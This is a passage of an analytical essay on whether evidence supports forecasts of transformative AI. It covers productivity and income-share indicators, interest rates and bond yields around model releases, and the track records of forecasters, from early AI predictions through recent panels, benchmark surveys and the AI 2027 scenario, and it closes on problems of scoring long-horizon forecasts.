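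Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab judged that the 12 readings contained no decisive evidence of transformation. It had reached the same judgement in its *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) about the May figures, in which two readings were strong and three were mild.

### Why six out of twelve is not decisive

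Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so we would expect about 2.4 of the 12 to read mild or strong, but six did. If the indicators were independent, six or more would do so by chance only about 2% of the time.

But the indicators are not independent. Software is counted in two of the shares, power stations account for a large part of energy use, and a rise in output usually raises output per hour. As an extreme example, suppose the 12 indicators formed four groups of three that always moved together. Only two groups would then need to cross the line for six indicators to do so, which would happen by chance 18% of the time.

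The choice of a flat trend after 2010 matters at least as much. Suppose a share has risen by a steady 0.3 points a year since 1997. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level. If it normally stays within 2 points of its trend, it gets a strong reading even though its growth has not sped up. The Stanford researchers chose a flat trend so that lasting gains count as evidence and a series that had been falling must recover before it counts. That is reasonable, since a transformation could begin as a long, slow trend. But a strong reading then shows only that the series has changed since 2010, not that AI caused the change. Both strong readings come from series that were already rising and have kept rising as before. The mild reading for information equipment reflects a return to the levels of the early 2000s.

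The transformation claim is most directly about growth in output and productivity, which are among the neutral readings. Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, was more hopeful in February 2026. He put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argued that companies were starting to see returns on their investment in AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that spending on data centres might have raised output even if no one was using AI productively. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend takes several quarters.

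Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), however, later found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on jobs and productivity were still small, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, growth of 2.7% is an ordinary boom, far below 20%.

### What interest rates ought to show

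Most of these indicators describe what has already happened. Interest rates could give an earlier warning, because they depend on what lenders and borrowers expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and that people who expect to be dead by then have even less. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract their money. An expected transformation should therefore raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), whether people expect it to enrich them or kill them. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while fast growth might make them more valuable.

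The simplest version of the argument uses a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. ρ measures how much people prefer having things sooner, and it rises with the yearly risk of extinction. σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is close to normal, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, and even if σ is 2, growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%.

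Actual rates are far below that. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, which he said was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that markets did not strongly expect 30% growth at any time in the next few decades. He added that rates would be a poor guide to whether markets expected 5% growth, because rates had already risen by more than three points since the pandemic, probably for other reasons such as the fight against inflation.

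Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and his co-authors studied inflation-linked bonds from several countries and growth forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Growth differed between these countries by a few percentage points at most, so the data are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at 30% growth.

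The test is also much less sensitive to a moderate probability of transformation than the figure of 31% suggests. Suppose a bond pays a fixed real sum in 30 years, and its buyers would normally accept 2% a year. If they see a 10% chance that everyone will by then be either dead or too rich to need the payment, they will pay 10% less for the bond. Its yield then rises to only 2.36%. A 50% chance raises it to about 4.4%. On these illustrative figures, a yield of 2.75% would fit a probability of about 20%, but if the normal rate were 2.5%, the same yield would fit a probability of about 7%. Since nobody knows the normal rate to within half a point, the test can rule out near-certainty but can hardly distinguish 5% from 20%.

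### Why the markets might mislead

In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two explanations for low long-term rates: transformation is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating it. Interest rates alone cannot show which is right. Normally, traders who think a price is wrong bet against it until it moves. A trader who expects a transformation could bet on higher rates, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree while money still matters. A trader who expects extinction has even less reason to bet, because nobody would be left to collect. That trader could instead borrow heavily and spend the money, but banks limit what they lend, and anyone who sees some chance of survival still has a reason to save. Rates may therefore contain very little information about what either kind of trader believes.

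The formula also has exceptions, several of which Chow and his co-authors discuss. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution, which lowers rates. If σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 20 points, this lowers the rate by 2 points. New products may keep extra money as useful as ever, so people who expect to be rich still want to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. And if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', a boom that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. New products and comparisons with neighbours can cancel the effect of expected growth, but not the effect of expected extinction.

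Economists disagree even about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before the change, because their wealth will determine how much machine labour they control. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In another model, which Maresca published in 2026, progress in AI raises growth but lowers the risk-free interest rate.

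### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors had been raising their forecasts of growth or of extinction, yields should have risen under the Ramsey rule. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

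To test whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured how yields changed around those dates. After allowing for the many bonds tested, chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. In a window of 30 days, it would do so 13% of the time, so the result for that window is not strong evidence.

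They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, for which the corresponding figures were 0.7% and 4%. They found no clear change around the other 13.

So investors probably do respond to news about AI, but it is unclear what they conclude from it. In a simple version of the standard model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth, in a country that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. The alternative is a fall of about 2.9 points in the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited plenty, which could happen only if investors had started with a probability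 at least that high. Andrews and Farboodi call these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the incomes of the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save more of their income and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. The price of insurance against an American default gives this little support, since it showed no strong pattern around the releases.

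Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell after companies released models that they kept under their own control, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download.

If good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are not clear evidence that investors doubt a transformation. High rates are also ambiguous, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises rates whether or not the technology succeeds, and because real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* describes several such influences that push rates in opposite directions. The Tracker's mild reading for interest rates therefore deserves less weight than its other readings.

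### What calm figures can and cannot rule out

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real effect. Suppose, for illustration, that growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so that the 95th percentile is about 4.5%. If AI added one point to average growth, a yearly figure would exceed 4.5% only 16% of the time. If it added five points, that would rise to 95%. A large change can therefore show up in economic data soon after it starts, but a small one often does not.

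Timing is a greater difficulty. Brynjolfsson's own research describes a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls while companies retrain staff and reorganise around a new technology, and rises only later. Change might also come suddenly, if a feedback loop in software ran for a year or two inside a few companies before it affected anything else. In either case, an evaluator should expect ordinary figures beforehand whether or not the claim is true, so such figures are little evidence either way.

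A gradual transformation is easier to test. Suppose the growth rate was 2.5% in 2026 and doubles at regular intervals until it reaches Nordhaus's 20%.

| Year in which growth reaches 20% | Growth passes 5% in | Growth passes 10% in |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2045 | 2032 | 2039 |
| 2060 | 2037 | 2049 |

Somebody who forecasts a gradual transformation by 2035 should accept the following American figures as evidence against it. The thresholds are only suggestions.

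- Output grows by less than 3.5% a year, on average, from 2028 to 2030. On the path in the table, it would grow by about 5%. The three-year average prevents a single year of recovery from a recession from deciding the matter.
- The Tracker's two measures of productivity growth are still neutral at the end of 2030.
- Capital's share of income is still below 50% at the end of 2030. Nordhaus's trend would put it at about 45% now, so it would have to rise by nearly four points a year to reach 80% by 2035, about eight times as fast as before.
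- Capital's share of the price of electronics, counted through the whole supply chain, has not risen by the end of 2030. If machines were starting to build machines with little human help, less of that price would go to workers.

Long-term interest rates are not on the list because economists cannot agree on which way they should move.

The same figures would be very weak evidence against a forecast for 2060, because that forecast has growth only just passing 3% by 2030, which is too close to normal to notice. Comparable evidence against it would be average growth of less than 3.5% from 2038 to 2040.

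Someone who expects a sudden transformation can reasonably reject all these tests, but then cannot cite the Tracker's mild and strong readings as support, since a sudden change could happen without them. They must offer other early evidence, such as what AI systems can do inside the companies that build them, or wait for the forecast date.

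## What forecasters' records show

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could not. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Famous misses like these, which doubters often quote, show only that some forecasters fail. To find out whether forecasts of machine intelligence are informative, researchers have to collect them by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then score their accuracy.

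### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. He and Sotala then compared how far in the future different groups had placed the event.

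Experts and non-experts made very similar predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and amateurs. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that people expect AI just before they die.

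Armstrong and Sotala could not check most of the predictions for accuracy, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Their study therefore does not show that experts know no more about the date than journalists do, and they allow that the experts might turn out more accurate. They measured agreement instead, and found that experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Two dates that far apart cannot both be nearly right, so many of the experts must have been badly wrong, although nobody could yet tell which.

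They also explain this with research on expert judgement, which finds that people become skilled at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback. Someone who forecasts human-level AI gets no feedback. That is a reason to look at questions with nearer deadlines, where forecasters learn how accurate they were.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest such test on threats to humanity began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The participants answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the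 answers to 38 were known.

Both groups expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
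| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

However, the four misses overlap as evidence, because all four results depended on how fast language models would improve. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening if they were independent, but the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, their figure for the least likely outcome, if a single cause drove them all. The outcomes were partly independent, so the misses are probably closer to one large mistake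 than to four.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

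Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that never predicts a break from the trend scores well on such questions but misses every break. The result therefore gives evaluators a useful standard, since anyone who departs from the trend line ought to have a reason. It is not evidence against a transformation, which would be the kind of break that the simple rules cannot foresee.

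### One year ahead

Forecasts made before ChatGPT may be a poor guide to what people can foresee now. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
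|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
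| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts, especially on mathematics, may be less impressive than they look. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the starting figures some weeks after the survey opened, so the median probably mixes answers from people who had seen the jump and people who had not. A rise to 40% is much easier to forecast from 24% than from 2%.

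The forecasts about the wider world were worse. Public concern about technology was less than a third of the median forecast, and revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. The starting figure for revenue was partly out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. If they had tripled the correct figure, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for only about $3 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest arose because revenue nearly quintupled. One participant, who had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue, noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this reverses the usual assumption that people overestimate how useful AI will be.

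The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for computer security, 65% for acting independently, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

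These respondents were far from typical. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They might have forecast benchmark results better because of that outlook, or because they had to look only one year ahead instead of three. The two surveys differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

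### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Repeated surveys can show whether people learn from their mistakes, which a one-off survey cannot. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research answered, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Panellists also write down their reasons, so a reader can later see which arguments led to wrong forecasts.

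Some of LEAP's forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

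GPT-5.2 passed the experts' forecast for 2030 within weeks. Their error looks less serious because, as a reader of the report commented, the set contained only 15 problems. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, the best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If the 15 problems are a fair sample of their kind, five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The earlier models had also solved different problems from one another, three in all, so GPT-5.2 improved on what AI could already do by less than the scores suggest.

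Other forecasts were too far off to be excused in this way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own answers as a member of the panel. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most panellists. AI reached about 40% in December 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

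### A mathematical problem due in 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians solved one over the next 25 years. Forecasters have repeatedly estimated when AI would solve another of them or a comparable problem.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
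|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves such a problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Somebody solves a further Millennium problem by the end of the year | 10% |

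The 2054 figure comes from Todd's account of the survey, and the last figure comes from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which also reports what happened. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a well-known question about points in a plane. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

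The AI researchers had predicted that the event was about thirty years away, and it happened in less than two. LEAP's experts did better than that comparison suggests, because an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens and the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

The reasons on each side are more instructive than the medians. Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, and that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, although the question asked only about solving a problem. Many thought that today's kind of AI could not produce deep new concepts. Panellists with high forecasts cited the gold medals at the Olympiad and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.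 The rate at which human mathematicians had solved the problems turned out to be a bad guide once machines did much of the work.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody can predict. They distinguished "grind", work that can be done roughly on schedule with enough effort and money, from insight, which cannot be scheduled this way. They were right that people could not predict when this proof would come, since the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050. But several hundred results in a single autumn suggest that computing power can now produce part of what mathematicians had counted as insight. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already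 toyed with. The full proof seemed different to him at first glance.

In a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis result deserves more weight than the earlier ones. Critics could say that the earlier problems were famous but happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. His argument answers one kind of cherry-picking objection, but it does not show how far the ability extends. Mathematics is unusually easy to practise because a computer can check a proof, and Understanding AI says the same systems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

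Some forecasts of this kind may still prove right by their own criteria. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question requires the AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might not count, because he steered Claude towards a promising approach before it outpaced him. Similarly, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay institute has not decided whether to award him the prize, because, as its president told the BBC, it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to help.

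### Grading a scenario by its speed

All these surveys cover separate events, but *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the small forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. In it, AI takes over the company's programming and then its research during 2027, and is superintelligent by the end of the year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by measuring how fast events were following it. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose much more slowly than predicted. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at about the pace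 their model implied, but at only two thirds of the pace on the graph they first published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category first to stop computing power from dominating the result. Averaging all fifteen directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. They sensibly preferred the lower figure because they already had a fair idea how much computing power there would be and were much less sure what it would achieve. Still, the choice of average changed the result by at least as much as the next five months of news did.

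In July they revised the figure to about 75%. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, so the later figures do not measure quite the same things as the first. Some of the scenario's predictions were also wrong in ways that a measure of speed does not capture. In the chapter for mid-2026, China merges its AI projects under state direction, and they acknowledge in the August update that this has not happened. In the scenario, the public also worries about AI far more than surveys show.

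The newest revision moves the forecast earlier again. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate on 10 November that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that AI able to replace all of a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

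Being five months ahead on this measure is consistent with the earlier 70% to 90%, which averaged over many measures, but it conflicts with the forecasters' model. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November. When forecasters come to believe something that their model had given a very low probability three months before, readers have good reason to doubt the model and to treat its new dates as tentative. The calculation also depends heavily on one report about one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

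A forecast can go wrong because of a single number. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built an influential model that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need and when companies could afford it. According to a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computing 30% more effective each year, and the reviewer puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% a year to a factor of 243.

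Most importantly, the dates for *AI 2027*'s predictions of transformation have not yet arrived. All the predictions graded so far concern the lead-up to automated research. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would start later and last about a year and a half instead of one year, but this calculation assumes that a takeoff will happen.

### Who came closest

Todd compared several groups over the 18 months before October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that only the heads of AI companies had usually been too optimistic. His examples go beyond test scores:

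- Most LEAP panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, four times out of five, tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It did so in April.
- Most expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.
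- *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd says the company heads were only a little too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months usually took between six and eighteen. That error is small for a manager planning next year's budget but large in proportion, since a five-year forecast that slipped by the same factor would take up to fifteen years. The heads also see unreleased models and decide what their companies build, so their success with short-term forecasts may owe a lot to inside information that doesn't extend far into the future.

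Todd's ranking is reasonable, but it covers one short period in which nearly every measure rose for the same reasons. A group that happened to expect fast progress would have looked skilled on all of them. Todd also singles out Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the advance in mathematics. Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but many well-known people make forecasts about AI, and someone was likely to be right by luck.

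Todd's account of why his forecasts were too slow is more useful. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a move from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. We can check this with log-odds, the logarithm of a score divided by what is left, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% raises it by 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% raises it by only 0.20. Someone who counts percentage points will therefore see almost no progress until shortly before the score rises sharply. Todd writes that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

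### When the test changes or runs out

Nearly all these records rely on benchmarks, which measure progress poorly over several years. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. FrontierMath was at 94% in 2026, so forecasts of its 2030 score test almost nothing, because the score will not reflect what AI learns in the meantime.

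Faulty questions can also keep the maximum score below 100%. Epoch AI notes that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are probably defective, and that 87% of all the tasks have been solved by at least one of the models it has run. The AI Digest respondents who forecast 88% were in effect predicting that a single model would solve about as many tasks as all of those models combined.

When a test becomes too easy or turns out to be flawed, researchers replace it, and the new one may measure on a different scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven systems that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its task-length test. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale would therefore double every 5.8 months on the new scale, with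 no change in the systems. This estimate rests on only seven systems, and its uncertainty range is 5.0 to 6.9 months.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included the faster trend on the new version of METR's test and new models that had kept up the fast pace. The new version may well be the better test, but part of the revision came from a change in how progress is measured.

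Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his collection came from METR's programme. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, most of the measurements are biased in the same direction, and several forecasts that agree may all share the same error.

Researchers build benchmarks for work that a computer can mark easily, such as programming and mathematics, and AI companies can train their systems on the same kind of work. There is hardly any record of forecasts about AI calming an angry customer or running a school, so an evaluator cannot assume that people have underestimated AI at those tasks too.

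### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

An evaluator could adopt the long-run view of the best short-run forecasters if those forecasters agreed with one another. To test whether they do, the Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurately each participant in the 2022 tournament answered the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various disasters by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

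Epoch AI saw something similar in the AI Digest survey. People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who in 2025 expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued that it was decades away. They differ partly in how far they think a good benchmark score reflects progress towards machines that can do everything.

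The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and all the participants were fairly good. If, for illustration, 30% of the variation in their scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run views would appear as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3). With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament might easily have failed to detect a real correlation.

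More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, both groups will have made another serious mistake about AI, though whether he does will depend partly on what he means by AGI.

### Fast machines and an ordinary economy

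Forecasters have been most accurate about AI's economic effects. Most of them expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has not. The same forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve.

Doubters can fairly say that this part of the record is closest to the transformation claim, which is about society, not test scores. But nearly everyone made the same forecast, so its success can't show whether believers or doubters are right about 2035. Even Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

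AI companies' revenue shows how both halves of the record can be true. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, more than superforecasters had expected by December. That equals only about a third of one per cent of the American economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year. At that size, revenue could exceed every forecast without noticeably changing the national figures. If, as an illustration, it then quadrupled in each of the next two years, it would equal about 5% of the economy, and forecasts that the economy will change little would face their first hard test.

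Believers point out that people have kept underestimating AI and conclude that everyone should forecast earlier dates. Some correction is reasonable, particularly for tests that a computer can mark, but its size is much harder to justify. Simon's forecast of machines that could do any human work was too early by at least four decades, while the researchers of 2024 predicted a great mathematical proof nearly three decades too late. In 2025 alone, the AI Digest respondents were too low on computer security, too high on software repair and almost exactly right on mathematics. Because the errors change direction from one period and subject to another, an evaluator can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed number of years.

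## Scoring forecasts that may never be settled

Forecasters build their track records on questions that resolve within a few years. Forecasts of radical change from machine intelligence may take decades to settle, and some predict human extinction, which would leave nobody to score them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because forecasters learn too slowly how accurate they were and good short-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

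Prizes do not help much either. At 4% interest, a prize of $1,000 payable in 2060 is worth about $260 today, which is little reward for a week's research. It may also lose its value in the cases that matter. If an organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) on a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is p normally does best by announcing p. But if the event is human extinction, the forecaster can collect only if it does not happen. The payment is then $100 × (1 − q²), where q is the announced probability, so the forecaster does best by announcing zero, whatever they believe.

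A boom could have a similar effect. If money would be worth only a fraction w as much to the forecaster afterwards, the best announcement is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If a tournament pays only on outcomes, someone who thinks a boom has a 50% chance, and expects money to be worth a tenth as much after it, has an incentive to report about 9%. Such a tournament would therefore push forecasts of radical change towards zero.

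### Paying forecasters to predict one another

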